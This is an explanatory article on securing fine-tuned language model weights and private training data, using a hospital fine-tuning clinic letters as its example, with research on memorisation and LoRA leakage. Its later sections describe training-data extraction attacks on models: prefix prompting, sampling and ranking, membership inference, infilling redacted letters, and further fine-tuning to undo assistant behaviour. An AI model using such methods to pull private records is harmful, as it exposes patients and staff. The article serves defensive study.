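# Protecting confidential model weights and fine-tuning data from insiders and other tenants in AI deployments

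## What is being protected, and from whom

Organisations adapt large language models to their own work by training them further on private documents, such as patient letters, contracts or source code. This produces a file of numbers, called weights. Anyone with a copy of that file can run the adapted model and may be able to recover some of the private documents from it, so the file and the documents need protecting together. Besides outside hackers, the threats include people with legitimate access to some part of the system and other customers whose programs run on the same machines.

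### Weights, fine-tuning and adapters

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who has the weights and the architecture, the fixed procedure for combining them, can run the model. A 70-billion-parameter model has 70 billion weights, which take up about 140 gigabytes at the common precision of 16 bits each.

To answer a request, the serving software splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. It multiplies these lists by successive tables of weights, through dozens of layers, to get a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. To avoid reprocessing the earlier text each time, it keeps intermediate results in a KV cache, in the memory of the graphics processors (GPUs) that do the arithmetic. If a doctor asks for a summary of a patient's notes, data derived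 from those notes stays in memory for as long as the cache lasts.

Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. These open-weight models are the usual starting point for fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, specialised dataset. The training program gives the model part of a doctor's letter, compares the model's prediction for the next token with the token the doctor wrote, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely. It repeats this many thousands of times.

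Adjusting all 70 billion numbers takes a lot of memory, so engineers often train an adapter instead, which is a small set of extra weights that the software adds to the full model when it runs. The standard method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves each original table W (d rows by k columns) unchanged and trains two thin tables, B (d by r) and A (r by k), so that the adapted layer uses W + BA. If d and k are both 8,192 and r is 16, W holds about 67 million numbers, and B and A together hold 262,144, or 0.4% as many.

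In *Towards Multidisciplinary Summarization of Hospital Stays*, Karacan, Bhargava and colleagues (2026) applied adapters of this rank to every linear layer of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B to sort sentences from intensive-care notes by section. The adapters add roughly 200 million weights, which take up about 400 megabytes as a file. They also stored the frozen weights at 4 bits instead of 16, which cut the memory for weights by about 75% and let the full model fit on a single 80-gigabyte GPU.

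An adapter can stay a separate file, or engineers can merge it into the base model. The pipeline in *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) trained fewer than 1% of the parameters of an 8-billion-parameter model, then merged them in, so no extra component remained at deployment. If the base model is public, merging does little to hide the change that the private data made, because anyone with the merged file can subtract the published weights and approximately recover it. A separate adapter is easier to steal, though, because a 400-megabyte file fits on any memory stick, while transferring a 140-gigabyte merged model may show up on a network monitor.

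### The hospital

A hospital that wants help with its clinic letters might fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter open-weight model on letters from its own archive. Staff would use the model through an internal web page, and the hospital would rent the GPUs for training and serving from a cloud company.

Much of this has a real counterpart at University Hospital Erlangen in Germany. Hou, Bert and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model there on 14,479 physician letters, which took about 58 hours on a workstation inside the hospital (*Fine-tuning a local LLaMA-3 large language model ...*). They had removed sensitive patient data from the 560 case summaries used in a preliminary trial, but they kept everything in the letters, including private details of patients and physicians.

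The results show that a fine-tuned model can acquire very specific knowledge. For a new case, the model supplied the name of the clinic's director and the senior title of the letter's author, neither of which was in the input. It also reproduced one doctor's habits. When the input for his letters contained the words "recommended treatment", the draft said the patient had asked for time to think, and when it contained "planned treatment", the draft said the patient had already agreed. These facts about staff are harmless, but they came from the weights, and memorisation (the storage of specific training records in the weights) could in principle cover patients too. Hou and colleagues accept that nobody can rule out private information being extracted from their fine-tuned model, and they consider the problem most acute when a hospital shares or publishes such a model.

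Erlangen never had to trust a cloud company, but it chose smaller models because its hardware was limited. Hospitals can run larger models in-house if they have enough hardware. *Simplifying radiology reports with large language models* (2026) used eight 80-gigabyte GPUs to run an unmodified Llama-3-70B on hospital-controlled servers. Few hospitals own comparable equipment. According to *Open LLM-based actionable incidental finding extraction from [18F]fluorodeoxyglucose PET-CT radiology reports* (2025), most British hospitals are unlikely to have even one high-end consumer GPU available. Lausanne University Hospital had limited computing capacity and rules against sending patient data to cloud services, so *"Small" Large Language Models in the Hospital* (2026) left 70-billion-parameter models out of its evaluation. A hospital that rents cloud hardware can run larger models, but it has to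 trust the cloud company.

### From raw letters to the API

The hospital's data changes form several times between the archive and the web page. The last step is the API (application programming interface), which the web page uses to send requests to the model.

| Stage | What exists in readable form | Who could reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw letters | Complete patient records | Clinicians, records staff, database administrators |
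| Training set | Thousands of letters in one file | The team preparing the data; administrators of the disk that holds it |
| Checkpoints | Snapshots of the adapter or weights, saved during training | Engineers running the training; administrators of the rented machines |
| Final weights or adapter | The finished model, before anyone encrypts it | The same engineers; anyone who receives or backs up a copy |
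| Storage | The whole model, unless the hospital encrypts it | Storage administrators; after encryption, whoever may use the key |
| GPU memory | Weights, prompts, answers and the KV cache | The cloud company's administrators; other customers, if the isolation between them fails |
| API | Prompts and answers | Every authorised member of staff; anyone with a stolen login |

Each step makes a copy, and nothing in the process deletes the earlier copies. In the archive, a records system can check who opens which patient's letter. Once the data team has exported the letters into one training file, anyone with permission to read that file can read them all. Checkpoints are easy to overlook because engineers save them only to recover from a crash, but each one reflects the letters the model has processed so far.

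The finished weights can also be exposed through unprotected copies. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide from the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, starts from the usual case, in which training takes place outside any protected environment and leaves an unencrypted copy of the weights. For the most sensitive models, the guide recommends destroying that copy once the encrypted version is in place, because the unencrypted copy is an easier target. It also warns that an insecure backup can expose the weights.

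Good security practice can create more copies of sensitive data. In *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), the US National Security Agency and its partner agencies advise operators to keep encrypted archive copies of every model release, and to log inputs, outputs and intermediate states to detect misuse. For a hospital, a log of inputs is a new store of patient data. The agencies list logs alongside weights as material to encrypt.

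### Three parties and two adversaries

Three parties are involved when a model answers requests on rented machines. The model owner needs the weights to stay secret. The data owner supplies the input and wants both the input and the answer kept private. The cloud operator runs the machines. Pattern Labs and Anthropic use much the same division, and note that an organisation that fine-tunes a base model on proprietary data may be the model owner. The hospital is in that position. The base model's developer has published its weights, so the only secret in the hospital's weights is how fine-tuning on the old letters changed them. The hospital is also the data owner, both of those letters and of whatever its staff type in today.

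One company can hold several of these roles. Google is both model owner and cloud operator when it sells the use of its Gemini models on its own cloud. If a hospital bought a ready-made inference service instead of bare machines, its supplier would run the serving software as well as the hardware. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* divides the work more finely, among seven parties, and sets out what each controls and what it should never hold. For example, the platform operator controls the host machine, networking, storage and monitoring, but should not get unencrypted weights, their keys or the decrypted contents of memory.

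An insider is a person with legitimate access to some part of the system. *Defining Insider Threats*, a page from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, defines the term broadly to include anyone who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them, such as vendors, contractors and repair staff. The threat need not be malicious, and CISA's examples include an employee who mislays a storage device or mistypes an email address. An engineer who copies the hospital's adapter to a laptop to test it at home would also count.

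On this definition, the cloud operator is an insider from the hospital's point of view. Its technicians have permission to run the machines but not to read what is on them. The same is true of the hospital's own database administrators, who count as insiders because they are able to read patients' letters, even though they have no business doing so. When NVIDIA introduced its design for running private models on customers' premises, it counted a cloud account among the environments that a customer controls. The customer does control the account, but not the host, the hypervisor (the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones), the storage, the network, the datacentre or the support desk beneath it. NVIDIA's own threat model lists all of these as points of privileged access.

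American health-privacy law also imposes duties on the operator. Guidance from the US health department, quoted by the law firm Mintz (2016), treats a cloud provider that stores patient data for a hospital as a "business associate", even if the provider holds only encrypted data and lacks the key. The provider's legal duties give the hospital a remedy after a leak, but they don't technically prevent an administrator from reading a machine's memory.

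The other adversary is a tenant, a customer who shares hardware or serving software with other customers. The hospital is itself a tenant and does not choose the others. They have no permission to access its data, but they can run their own code on equipment it also uses. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* lists, among cloud operators' concerns, a customer's program that tries to break through the host's security boundaries. A hostile tenant needs some flaw in the partition between customers, whereas an insider can often do harm while the system works as designed.

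In practice the categories of attacker overlap, because an outsider who steals an administrator's password gains the administrator's access. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore plan for an adversary who controls every machine outside the protected area, whether through a break-in or an inside job.

### Encryption at rest, in transit and in use

Encryption at rest protects files on a disk, and encryption in transit protects data crossing a network. Cloud data normally has both protections but is decrypted during processing, according to *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST.

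Encryption at rest protects the hospital against a thief who steals a disk, provided the key is stored elsewhere. It does not stop anyone who is authorized to use the key. The most convenient place to store the key is the cloud operator's own key-management service, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that the operator can technically reach a key there, regardless of the access policy. Encryption in transit ends at the server, which has to decrypt a prompt before the model can process it.

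Ordinary inference lacks encryption in use, which would protect data while a processor works on it. Each layer of a model multiplies input numbers by weights and adds up the results. Ordinary encryption turns a weight of 0.37 into what looks like random bits, and multiplying by those bits gives nonsense. So the serving software loads readable weights into GPU memory alongside the prompts, and in a busy service the weights stay there all day. Homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers, would remove the need for readable weights, but in June 2025 Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it too immature for the scale and speed of AI inference. The practical alternative is to decrypt the weights only inside a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated area whose memory the host's operating system and administrators cannot read.

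NVIDIA likewise describes conventional systems as leaving data and models in plaintext, exposed to system administrators. NVIDIA sells hardware that addresses this problem, as does Intel, which employs Knoll of the NIST draft. Their commercial interest is a reason for care over how well the hardware works, but the problem itself arises because conventional systems must decrypt data and weights to compute with them.

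### What controls on the API leave uncovered

Hospital staff would notice the login page, the list of permitted users and perhaps a filter on the model's answers. These defences all act on the user interface or the API. The claim at issue is that they protect only one route to the secrets, which are also held in the underlying storage, memory and caches.

Official advice is at least consistent with this. The NSA and its partners treat securing the API, encrypting stored weights, encrypting network traffic and isolating weight storage as separate jobs. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research institute RAND, makes a similar distinction. According to Fierce Network's *Model weights are the heart of AI's intelligence*, the report names at least five settings in which weights need protection: the public API, training, research, internal deployment and deployment on customers'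 premises. RAND warns that compromised weights give an attacker direct access and an almost unrestrained ability to abuse them. But the report focuses on leading AI developers, whose weights are themselves very valuable. The hospital's base model is free to download, so a stolen copy of its fine-tuned model would harm patients only through what the model retained from the letters.

The claim could therefore be weaker than it sounds. Copied weights might reveal little more about patients than repeated queries through the API would. Or the lower routes might be so hard to use that a hospital with a limited budget should protect the API first, since far more people can log in to the web page than can administer the machines behind it.

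## How fine-tuning stores training records in a model's weights

How much a stolen copy of the hospital's model would reveal about patients depends on what fine-tuning stored in it. Fine-tuning only trains the model to predict the letters better, but the model can't predict some strings without storing them.

### Why the loss falls on rare strings

The training program scores each prediction with a number called the loss. If the model gave probability p to the token the doctor wrote, the loss for that token is −ln p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows as p shrinks. The program then calculates how each trainable weight affected the loss and adjusts that weight slightly to reduce the loss.

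Most of a clinic letter is easy to predict. After "Thank you for referring this", a model trained on web text already gives "patient" a high probability, so the loss is small and fine-tuning on that word barely changes the weights. A six-digit hospital number is harder to predict because no rule of grammar or medicine determines its digits. If each digit is one token and the model starts by giving the correct one a probability of 0.1, the loss is 2.3 per digit. Fine-tuning can lower that loss only by making those particular digits more likely after that particular text. The correction is also larger for these digits than for predictable words, because the gradient on the correct token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. The value of 1 − p is 0.9 for each digit and 0.02 for a word with a probability of 0.98.

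Savine (2024), in *AI Safety*, notes that a model could in theory reach the lowest loss by memorising the next token after every passage in its training set, but that the size of pre-training data largely prevents this. A fine-tuning set of a few thousand letters is too small to prevent it. One correction has little effect, but engineers often run through a small dataset several times (each pass is an epoch), so the same hospital number gets the same correction repeatedly.

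A model can reliably reproduce a token whose probability is well below 1. With greedy decoding, where the software always picks the most probable token, any token with a probability above 0.5 is sure to appear, because no other token can be more likely. *How LoRA Remembers?* (Xu, Hong et al., 2026) treats this probability, equivalent to a loss of ln 2 (about 0.69), as the threshold for reliable recall. If fine-tuning raises the probability of each digit of the hospital number from 0.1 to 0.6, greedy decoding after the right text returns the whole number every time. Software that samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities would return it in about 5% of attempts (0.6 to the sixth power), compared with one in a million before fine-tuning.

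A model can have a low average loss on a text and still fail to reproduce it. Xu and colleagues trained adapters to store long texts and found cases where the average loss was close to zero but almost no tokens came out right, because one wrong token changes the context for everything after it. A model can presumably also recall part of a text whose average loss is unremarkable, such as a phone number in a letter, if every digit of the number is above the threshold.

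A model can also memorise training records before it has trained for too long. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, added a single sentence containing a social security number to 5 megabytes of financial news. They trained a small network of an older type on this text and stopped when its loss on unseen text was lowest. The network had only about 600,000 weights, too few to hold the whole dataset. Given the start of the sentence and the first two to four digits, it completed the number.

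### How researchers measure memorisation

A model can reproduce a training text without having memorised it, since any competent model can finish a stock phrase. Measures of memorisation differ mainly in how they distinguish it from good prediction.

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the most common definition of memorisation, called extractable memorisation. A string s is extractable with k tokens of context if the training data contains a k-token passage followed directly by s, and the model outputs s when prompted with that passage under greedy decoding. For example, if a letter in the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with those digits, the number is extractable with four words of context. The paper's experiments used 50-token strings, about 25 words each.

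This test is easy to run, but it also counts text that any model could predict. As a baseline, a GPT-2 model with a different training set was given the same prompts. It completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a similarly sized GPT-Neo model that had trained on them.

Counterfactual memorisation builds the comparison into the definition. For a training record x,

mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x), where S contains x] − E[M(A(S′), x), where S′ does not contain x]

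Here A is the training procedure, S and S′ are random subsets of the data, E is the average over many subsets and training runs, and M is the trained model's performance on x. If models trained with a certain letter predict 90% of its tokens correctly, and models trained without it predict 70%, the letter's score is 0.2. This score comes closest to what people mean by memorisation, but estimating it requires training hundreds or thousands of models, which Carlini, Lee and colleagues consider impractical for large models.

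Exposure, which comes from *The Secret Sharer*, needs only one trained model. The tester plants a random secret, called a canary, in the training data. After training, the tester ranks every value the secret could have had by the probability the model gives it. Then

exposure = log₂(number of possible values) − log₂(rank of the real one)

A six-digit number has a million possible values, and log₂ of a million is 19.93. If the planted number ranks first, its exposure is 19.93 − 0 = 19.93 bits, the maximum. At rank 1,000, it is 19.93 − 9.97, or about 10 bits. At rank 500,000, the middle of the list, it is 1 bit, about what to expect if training left no trace. Each extra bit halves the number of guesses an attacker needs.

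In one of the original experiments, the canary was "The random number is 281265017". It ranked first, and the trained model assigned it about 15 times the probability of the runner-up, which differed by a single digit. Exposure works for hospital numbers and dates of birth, but not for a free-text diagnosis, because nobody can list all the alternatives.

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) argues that any claim of memorisation needs a control group of similar texts from outside the training data. The paper tests OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data is public, on Wikipedia passages. The model correctly produced the next 10 tokens for 7.54% of the passages it had trained on and 1.84% of those it had not, so about 24% of the apparent extractions were good predictions rather than memorisation. Phone numbers are about as short, so claims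 that a model has memorised them need the same check.

Longer training texts, by contrast, can leave traces in the weights that never appear in a model's answers. For 50-token passages from books, Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B gives unseen text such tiny probabilities that anything above a threshold between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹ counts as evidence of memorisation. No realistic number of queries would produce a passage with a probability near that threshold. This is some reason to think copied weights reveal more than the API, although a thief would still have to turn those traces back into text.

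### What makes memorisation more likely

Repetition of training data has the best-documented effect on memorization. In Carlini, Lee and colleagues' tests on pre-trained models, the share of extractable strings rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of copies, and models rarely reproduced strings that appeared only a few times.

Fine-tuning seems to need far fewer repetitions. Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, trained adapters on emails from the energy company Enron and prompted the models with the text that came before a phone number. Llama-3.2-1B returned 33.5% of the numbers from emails included once in the training set and 73.6% from emails included five times. Qwen-2.5-1.5B returned 44.8% and 94.4%. Training ran for three epochs, so even an email included once was used three times.

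Hospital archives contain a lot of repetition. The Erlangen model could supply its clinic director's name presumably because that name appeared on many letters. Patients' details recur too. Bossy, Vignoud and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs*, used a set of clinical notes with 1,304 records for only 296 patients, an average of more than four each. They consider ten copies of a record a realistic test for medical data. A patient with a chronic illness, whose history doctors paste from one letter into the next, is for this reason more exposed than someone who attended once.

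Extra passes over the training data increase memorisation much as extra copies of a record do. Bossy and colleagues mostly studied federated learning, in which several hospitals train a shared model without pooling their records, and found that memorisation rose with every round of training. When they pooled the data, as a single hospital would, memorisation kept growing after a certain number of steps while accuracy on medical questions hardly improved. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) reports substantial memorisation even after adapter training was cut from 50 epochs to 20 because some runs became unstable. In the same experiments, joining several training examples into one long sequence, a common way to save computing time, greatly reduced what the adapters memorised.

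Larger models memorise more. Carlini, Lee and colleagues found that among GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 6 billion weights, a tenfold increase in size added 19 percentage points to the share of test strings they could extract. GPT-2 models showed no such growth on the same prompts, so better general prediction does not explain the increase. Bossy and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuning when they scored approximate reproduction of clinical notes on a scale where 1 means complete memorisation of every test passage. For notes that appeared once, adapters on a 3-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.01, and those on a 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.10.

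Length matters in two opposite ways. A longer prompt makes recall easier. Carlini, Lee and colleagues extracted 33% of their test strings from the 6-billion-parameter model with 50 tokens of context, and 65% with 450. A longer target makes recall harder. Xu and colleagues found that the loss reduction an adapter achieves follows a power law,

ΔL = C · r^α · ℓ^(−β) + b

where r is the adapter's rank, ℓ is the length of the text, and the other letters are constants fitted to each model and dataset. With α and β positive, a higher rank stores more and a longer text is harder to store. The formula fits very closely for both of the 8-billion-parameter models they tried.

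They also trained adapters on an artificial phone book. At rank 16, ordinary fine-tuning stored 37.8% of the numbers exactly in Llama 3.1 8B and 84.8% in Qwen3-8B. At rank 64, it stored 59.3% and 100%, respectively. Storing numbers was the whole task, so these figures are closer to an upper limit than to an estimate for clinic letters. Two models of the same size can also differ by more than a factor of two in how much they store, as these did at rank 16.

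### Which weight matrices store the most

An adapter can be applied to just part of a model. Each layer has an attention part, which lets every token draw information from earlier ones, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Attention uses four tables of weights. The query and key tables determine which earlier tokens matter, the value table determines what information to take from them, and the output table feeds the result back into the model.

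Savine tested these tables on PHEE, a dataset of short descriptions of adverse drug events from case reports and the medical literature, about 36 tokens each. He fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on about 3,000 of them for three epochs, with adapters on one or two tables at a time, and kept about 1,000 for testing. He then tried membership inference, which means deciding whether a given record was in the training data. He compared each record's probability under the fine-tuned model with its probability under the original model. If fine-tuning had made a record much more likely, it was probably in the training data.

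He reports the results as an AUC, the chance that the test ranks a random training record above a random unseen one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Table with an adapter | AUC at rank 1 | AUC at rank 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Query | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Key | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Value | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Output | 0.77 | 0.80 |

The value and output tables leak more than the other two, although all four adapters have the same number of weights. At rank 1, each adapter has 262,144 weights, about 0.004% of the model (the paper gives 0.4%, which seems to be an error). With adapters on all four tables, raising the rank increased leakage up to about rank 50 and made little difference after that.

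An AUC of 0.8 means that someone with access to the model can often tell whose records were in the training set, but not that they can read those records. Membership alone may reveal a patient's diagnosis if the clinic treats a single disease. To test whether a record's text could be extracted, Savine added extra copies of one record to the training set and prompted the model with the record's first half. With 16 copies and a rank-1 adapter on the output table, the model reproduced the 26-token second half word for word, but only when sampling was almost greedy. With 32 copies, it did so even when sampling was much more random. Because the test used only one record, it shows that such a small adapter can store a sentence, but not how often this happens.

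The hospital can't simply avoid fine-tuning the value and output tables. Savine points out that these tables also tended to contribute most to task performance in the original LoRA experiments.

### Do adapters memorise less than full fine-tuning?

In direct comparisons, models fine-tuned with adapters usually memorise less of their training data than fully fine-tuned models. Bossy and colleagues mixed clinical notes into three sets of medical questions and answers, and fine-tuned models either fully or with adapters. They prompted each model with up to 500 tokens of a note and checked whether it reproduced the next 50. Before fine-tuning, the models reproduced fewer than 0.06% of the passages exactly, so the notes were almost certainly not in their earlier training data. After fine-tuning on pooled data, adapters led to less memorisation than full fine-tuning in every model tested, with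 similar accuracy on medical questions. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama, with three copies of each note, the approximate reproduction score was 0.06 after full fine-tuning and 0.004 with adapters.

The advantage depends heavily on rank. These are their results for the same model:

| Adapter rank | Exact matches, one copy | Exact matches, ten copies | Accuracy on medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
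| 4 | 0.03% | 0% | 50.9% |
| 16 | 0.05% | 0.31% | 51.2% |
| 64 | 0.31% | 21.1% | 51.1% |
| 256 | 0.57% | 49.0% | 54.2% |
| 1024 | 0.63% | 49.8% | 53.0% |

Raising the rank from 16 to 64 multiplied the leakage of repeated notes by almost 70 and did not improve accuracy. Rank 256 did improve accuracy by three points, so an engineer who tunes only for accuracy could well choose it.

The advantage of adapters also varies at the hospital's scale. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama, adapters cut the approximate-reproduction score from 0.55 to 0.17 on legal summaries, but only from 0.55 to 0.50 on financial documents. On clinical notes with a single copy, they cut it from 0.17 to 0.10.

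The effect has no settled explanation, but two possible ones are consistent with the table. Bossy and colleagues suggest that a low-rank update can hold the patterns that many records share but not the details of single records. According to theoretical work they also cite, training a low-rank adapter resembles training with added noise, with less noise at higher ranks.

The limited number of weights in an adapter would not by itself prevent it from storing personal details. The rank-16 adapters described earlier for a 70-billion-parameter model have about 200 million weights. For an archive the size of Erlangen's, that is nearly 14,000 weights per letter, which is plenty of room for a name and a phone number. Rank-16 adapters for Llama-3.2-1B have about 11 million weights, so the same rank setting gives a larger model much more room to store records.

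### Why two studies of adapters disagree

Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, describe LoRA fine-tuning as highly resistant to data extraction. In their tests, adapters produced almost no detectable copying even with 20 copies of every training text, while paraphrased copying after full fine-tuning exceeded 50% under the same conditions. Al Sahili and colleagues, however, recovered from adapters a third or more of the phone numbers that each appeared in a single training email.

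| | Wang and Li | Al Sahili and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Scientific papers; doctor–patient chats | Enron emails with phone numbers |
| Models | GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion weights; Llama 1B and 8B | Llama 1B; Qwen 1.5B |
| Standard adapter | Rank 16, on attention | Rank 16, on attention and feed-forward tables |
| Repetition | Up to 20 copies, 10 epochs (GPT-2) | Up to 5 copies, 3 epochs |
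| Prompt | A start marker only | The real text before the number |
| Success | Plagiarism detector, or a similarity score above 0.8 | Every digit correct |

Repetition can't explain why Wang and Li's adapters memorised less than those trained on the emails, because their heaviest setting repeated each text 200 times, compared with at most 15 for the emails. Rank doesn't explain it either, since both studies used 16 as their standard setting. The choice of model explains little. Bossy and colleagues suspect that GPT-2's adapters memorised so little because the model is old and small, but Wang and Li also tested an instruction-tuned version of the same Llama-3.2-1B, and only a few of its outputs came close to a training text.

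Differences in the data could explain part of the gap. Wang and Li chose papers published after GPT-2's training, but the Enron emails have been public for two decades, and the base models may already have trained on them. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes how fine-tuning can bring out text that a model memorised in earlier training, such as passages from *New York Times* articles recovered from ChatGPT. Al Sahili and colleagues give no recovery rate for their models before fine-tuning, so the models could have memorised some of the 33.5% earlier. Other recovered numbers could have been in the prompt already, for instance in a quoted reply, or could be switchboard numbers that appear in many emails.

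However, earlier training can't easily explain why recovery rose with the number of copies. If the emails in each group were otherwise alike, fine-tuning must have caused at least the increase from 33.5% to 73.6%.

The studies' prompts differed more. Wang and Li generated 1,000 texts from each model using only a start marker and checked whether any resembled the training data. A model could store thousands of records and still produce few of them in 1,000 random attempts. This test easily caught memorization from full fine-tuning, but it mostly detects text that a model produces unprompted. Al Sahili and colleagues gave the model the text leading up to a specific number and asked for that number. A member of the hospital's staff who has one of a patient's letters and wants a detail from another is in a similar position.

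Bossy and colleagues' results show that prompts alone do not explain the gap. The researchers also supplied the real preceding text, but at rank 16 they recovered only 0.05% of single-copy passages. However, they required 50 correct tokens in a row, while a phone number takes perhaps ten. If a model gets each token right 90% of the time, it completes 10 tokens in about 35% of cases and 50 tokens in about 0.5%. This is only an illustration, because real tokens are not independent, but it suggests that target length alone could make the measured recovery rate alarming or negligible for much the same degree of memorisation.

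Another reason Wang and Li's success criterion misses short secrets is that their similarity score compares the overall meaning of two texts. If a model wrote a new email around a real person's phone number, the number would barely affect the score.

So the prompt and the success criterion probably explain most of the disagreement, though it is unknown how much the age of the Enron data contributes. Training settings may also matter. Al Sahili and colleagues put adapters on more tables and used a larger scaling factor, which multiplies the adapter's effect. They also report a single learning rate (the size of each correction), whereas Bossy and colleagues searched for the best one and found that a poor choice can noticeably increase how much adapters memorise. Running both kinds of test on the same adapter, with the untuned model as a control, would settle the question.

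Wang and Li's result is good evidence that the hospital's adapter will not spontaneously recite whole letters, but weak evidence that it has not stored names and phone numbers. None of these experiments scored phone numbers on a large model. Bossy and colleagues tested a 70-billion-parameter model but scored 50-token passages, while Al Sahili and colleagues scored phone numbers but on models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. Since larger models generally memorise more, the hospital would be unwise to assume that its own figure for phone numbers is lower than the one Al Sahili and colleagues found.

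## How stored records are recovered through prompts, APIs and copied weights

The researchers who measured memorisation could check every answer against the training data, but an attacker has at most a few of the training letters and must distinguish a patient's real phone number from one the model invented. How much the attacker can recover depends on their access, which ranges from text output through a web login to all the model's weights in a stolen file.

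### Prompts that return only text

Anyone on the hospital's staff can type a prompt and read the answer. The simplest attack is to type the start of a passage from the training data and let the model continue it, as Al Sahili and colleagues did to recover phone numbers. Wang and Asokan (2026) tried this on a larger model in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B for five epochs on 10,000 Enron emails, then gave it prompts that stopped just before an email address. With greedy decoding, the model returned 35.9% of the addresses.

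An attacker who has no letters can generate a lot of text from a nearly empty prompt and then look for passages that came from training. Repetition is one clue, because memorised passages tend to recur while invented ones vary.

Sampling and ranking works better if the attacker also knows what comes after the missing detail. Wang and Asokan drew 16 candidate addresses for each gap, added the text that followed, and kept the candidate that made the whole passage most probable. This raised recovery by 14 percentage points, to 49.9%. But the ranking step needs the model's probabilities for text the attacker supplies. Many commercial APIs don't provide these, according to *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026). There is also no reason for a chat page like the hospital's to show them.

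### Testing whether a record was in the training data

Membership inference starts from a record the attacker already has, such as a letter about a named patient. A low loss on a routine letter proves little, so the attacker needs to know whether the loss is lower than it would be without training on that letter. In principle, the best test is a likelihood ratio:

Λ(x) = P(observed loss on x, if x was in the training data) / P(observed loss on x, if it was not)

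To estimate the two probabilities, an attacker can train many "shadow" models, some with the record and some without. Savine's method needs only one reference model, the model before fine-tuning, and measures how much fine-tuning raised the record's log-probability. Suppose it rises from −60 to −55 for a routine letter, a gain of 5, and from −120 to −80 for an unusual one, a gain of 40. The unusual letter is still less probable, but it is much more likely to have been in the training set.

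The attacker then has to choose a threshold. Savine's AUC averages over every possible threshold, including ones that wrongly flag half the records that were not in the training data, so researchers increasingly report the share of true members an attack catches at a fixed, low false-positive rate. In *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, Niu, Ge and Huang (2026) caught 42.0% of members on average at a false-positive rate of 5%, compared with 5% for guessing. They tested commercial models, including GPT-5-Chat, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Claude-4.5-Haiku, using only the text the models returned.

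Even so, a 5% false-positive rate produces many false alarms. Suppose an attacker tests 10,000 people, of whom 500 have letters in the hospital's training set. At those rates, the attack flags 210 of them correctly and 475 other people wrongly, so most of the people it flags are not in the training set. If the false-positive rate were 0.1% and the attack still found the same 210, it would wrongly flag about ten. The models' developers also don't publish their training data, so the 42% detection rate depends on how well the researchers could label texts as members or non-members. On the other hand, a letter in a small fine-tuning set is probably easier to detect than one document among the billions used in pre-training.

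### Filling the gaps in redacted letters

Most language models write from left to right. A diffusion language model starts with blanks and fills them in over several steps, in any order, using the text on both sides. Wang and Asokan considered an attacker who gets a redacted copy of the training data, for instance because a court ordered its release with names and numbers blacked out. The attacker puts blanks where the redactions are and has the model fill them in.

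They fully fine-tuned two diffusion models on the Enron emails and then tested them. The table gives the share of details each model restored exactly.

| Model | Detail | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | Email addresses | 1.4% | 40.5% |
| LLaDA-8B | Phone numbers | 0.3% | 28.9% |
| Dream-7B | Email addresses | 2.1% | 10.8% |
| Dream-7B | Phone numbers | 0.1% | 35.8% |

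The "before" column shows that these two models could restore almost none of the details until they were fine-tuned. Al Sahili and colleagues' experiment lacked this control. The result makes earlier training a less likely explanation for their findings, but it doesn't prove that their models also needed fine-tuning to restore the details.

The experiments also give reason to doubt that adapters always reduce leakage. When Wang and Asokan gave LLaDA the first and last 25 tokens of a 100-token passage from a general text collection, it restored the middle exactly in 0.41% of cases after full fine-tuning and 0.72% with adapters. For Dream, the rates were 0.14% and 0.34%. These rates are tiny, but both models leaked more with adapters, the reverse of what Bossy and colleagues found for ordinary models.

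The hospital's model writes from left to right, so it can't fill blanks this way. But an attacker can still exploit the redacted letters by sampling and ranking, which recovered more email addresses from LLaMA-2-7B than infilling did from either diffusion model. A hospital that publishes de-identified letters for research should therefore not train its model on the originals.

### Further training through an API

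Some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model without giving them its weights, which lets an attacker change the model's behaviour. Chat models rarely recite their training text in response to standard extraction prompts, because developers have trained them to respond as assistants. Further training can undo this effect, as it did when ChatGPT reproduced the *New York Times* passages.

A. Feder Cooper stresses in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that only data from earlier training counts as recovered, because the attacker already has the data used in the new fine-tuning. The hospital's letters become earlier training data as soon as anyone fine-tunes its finished model again. If the hospital let each department fine-tune the model, one department might recover another's letters.

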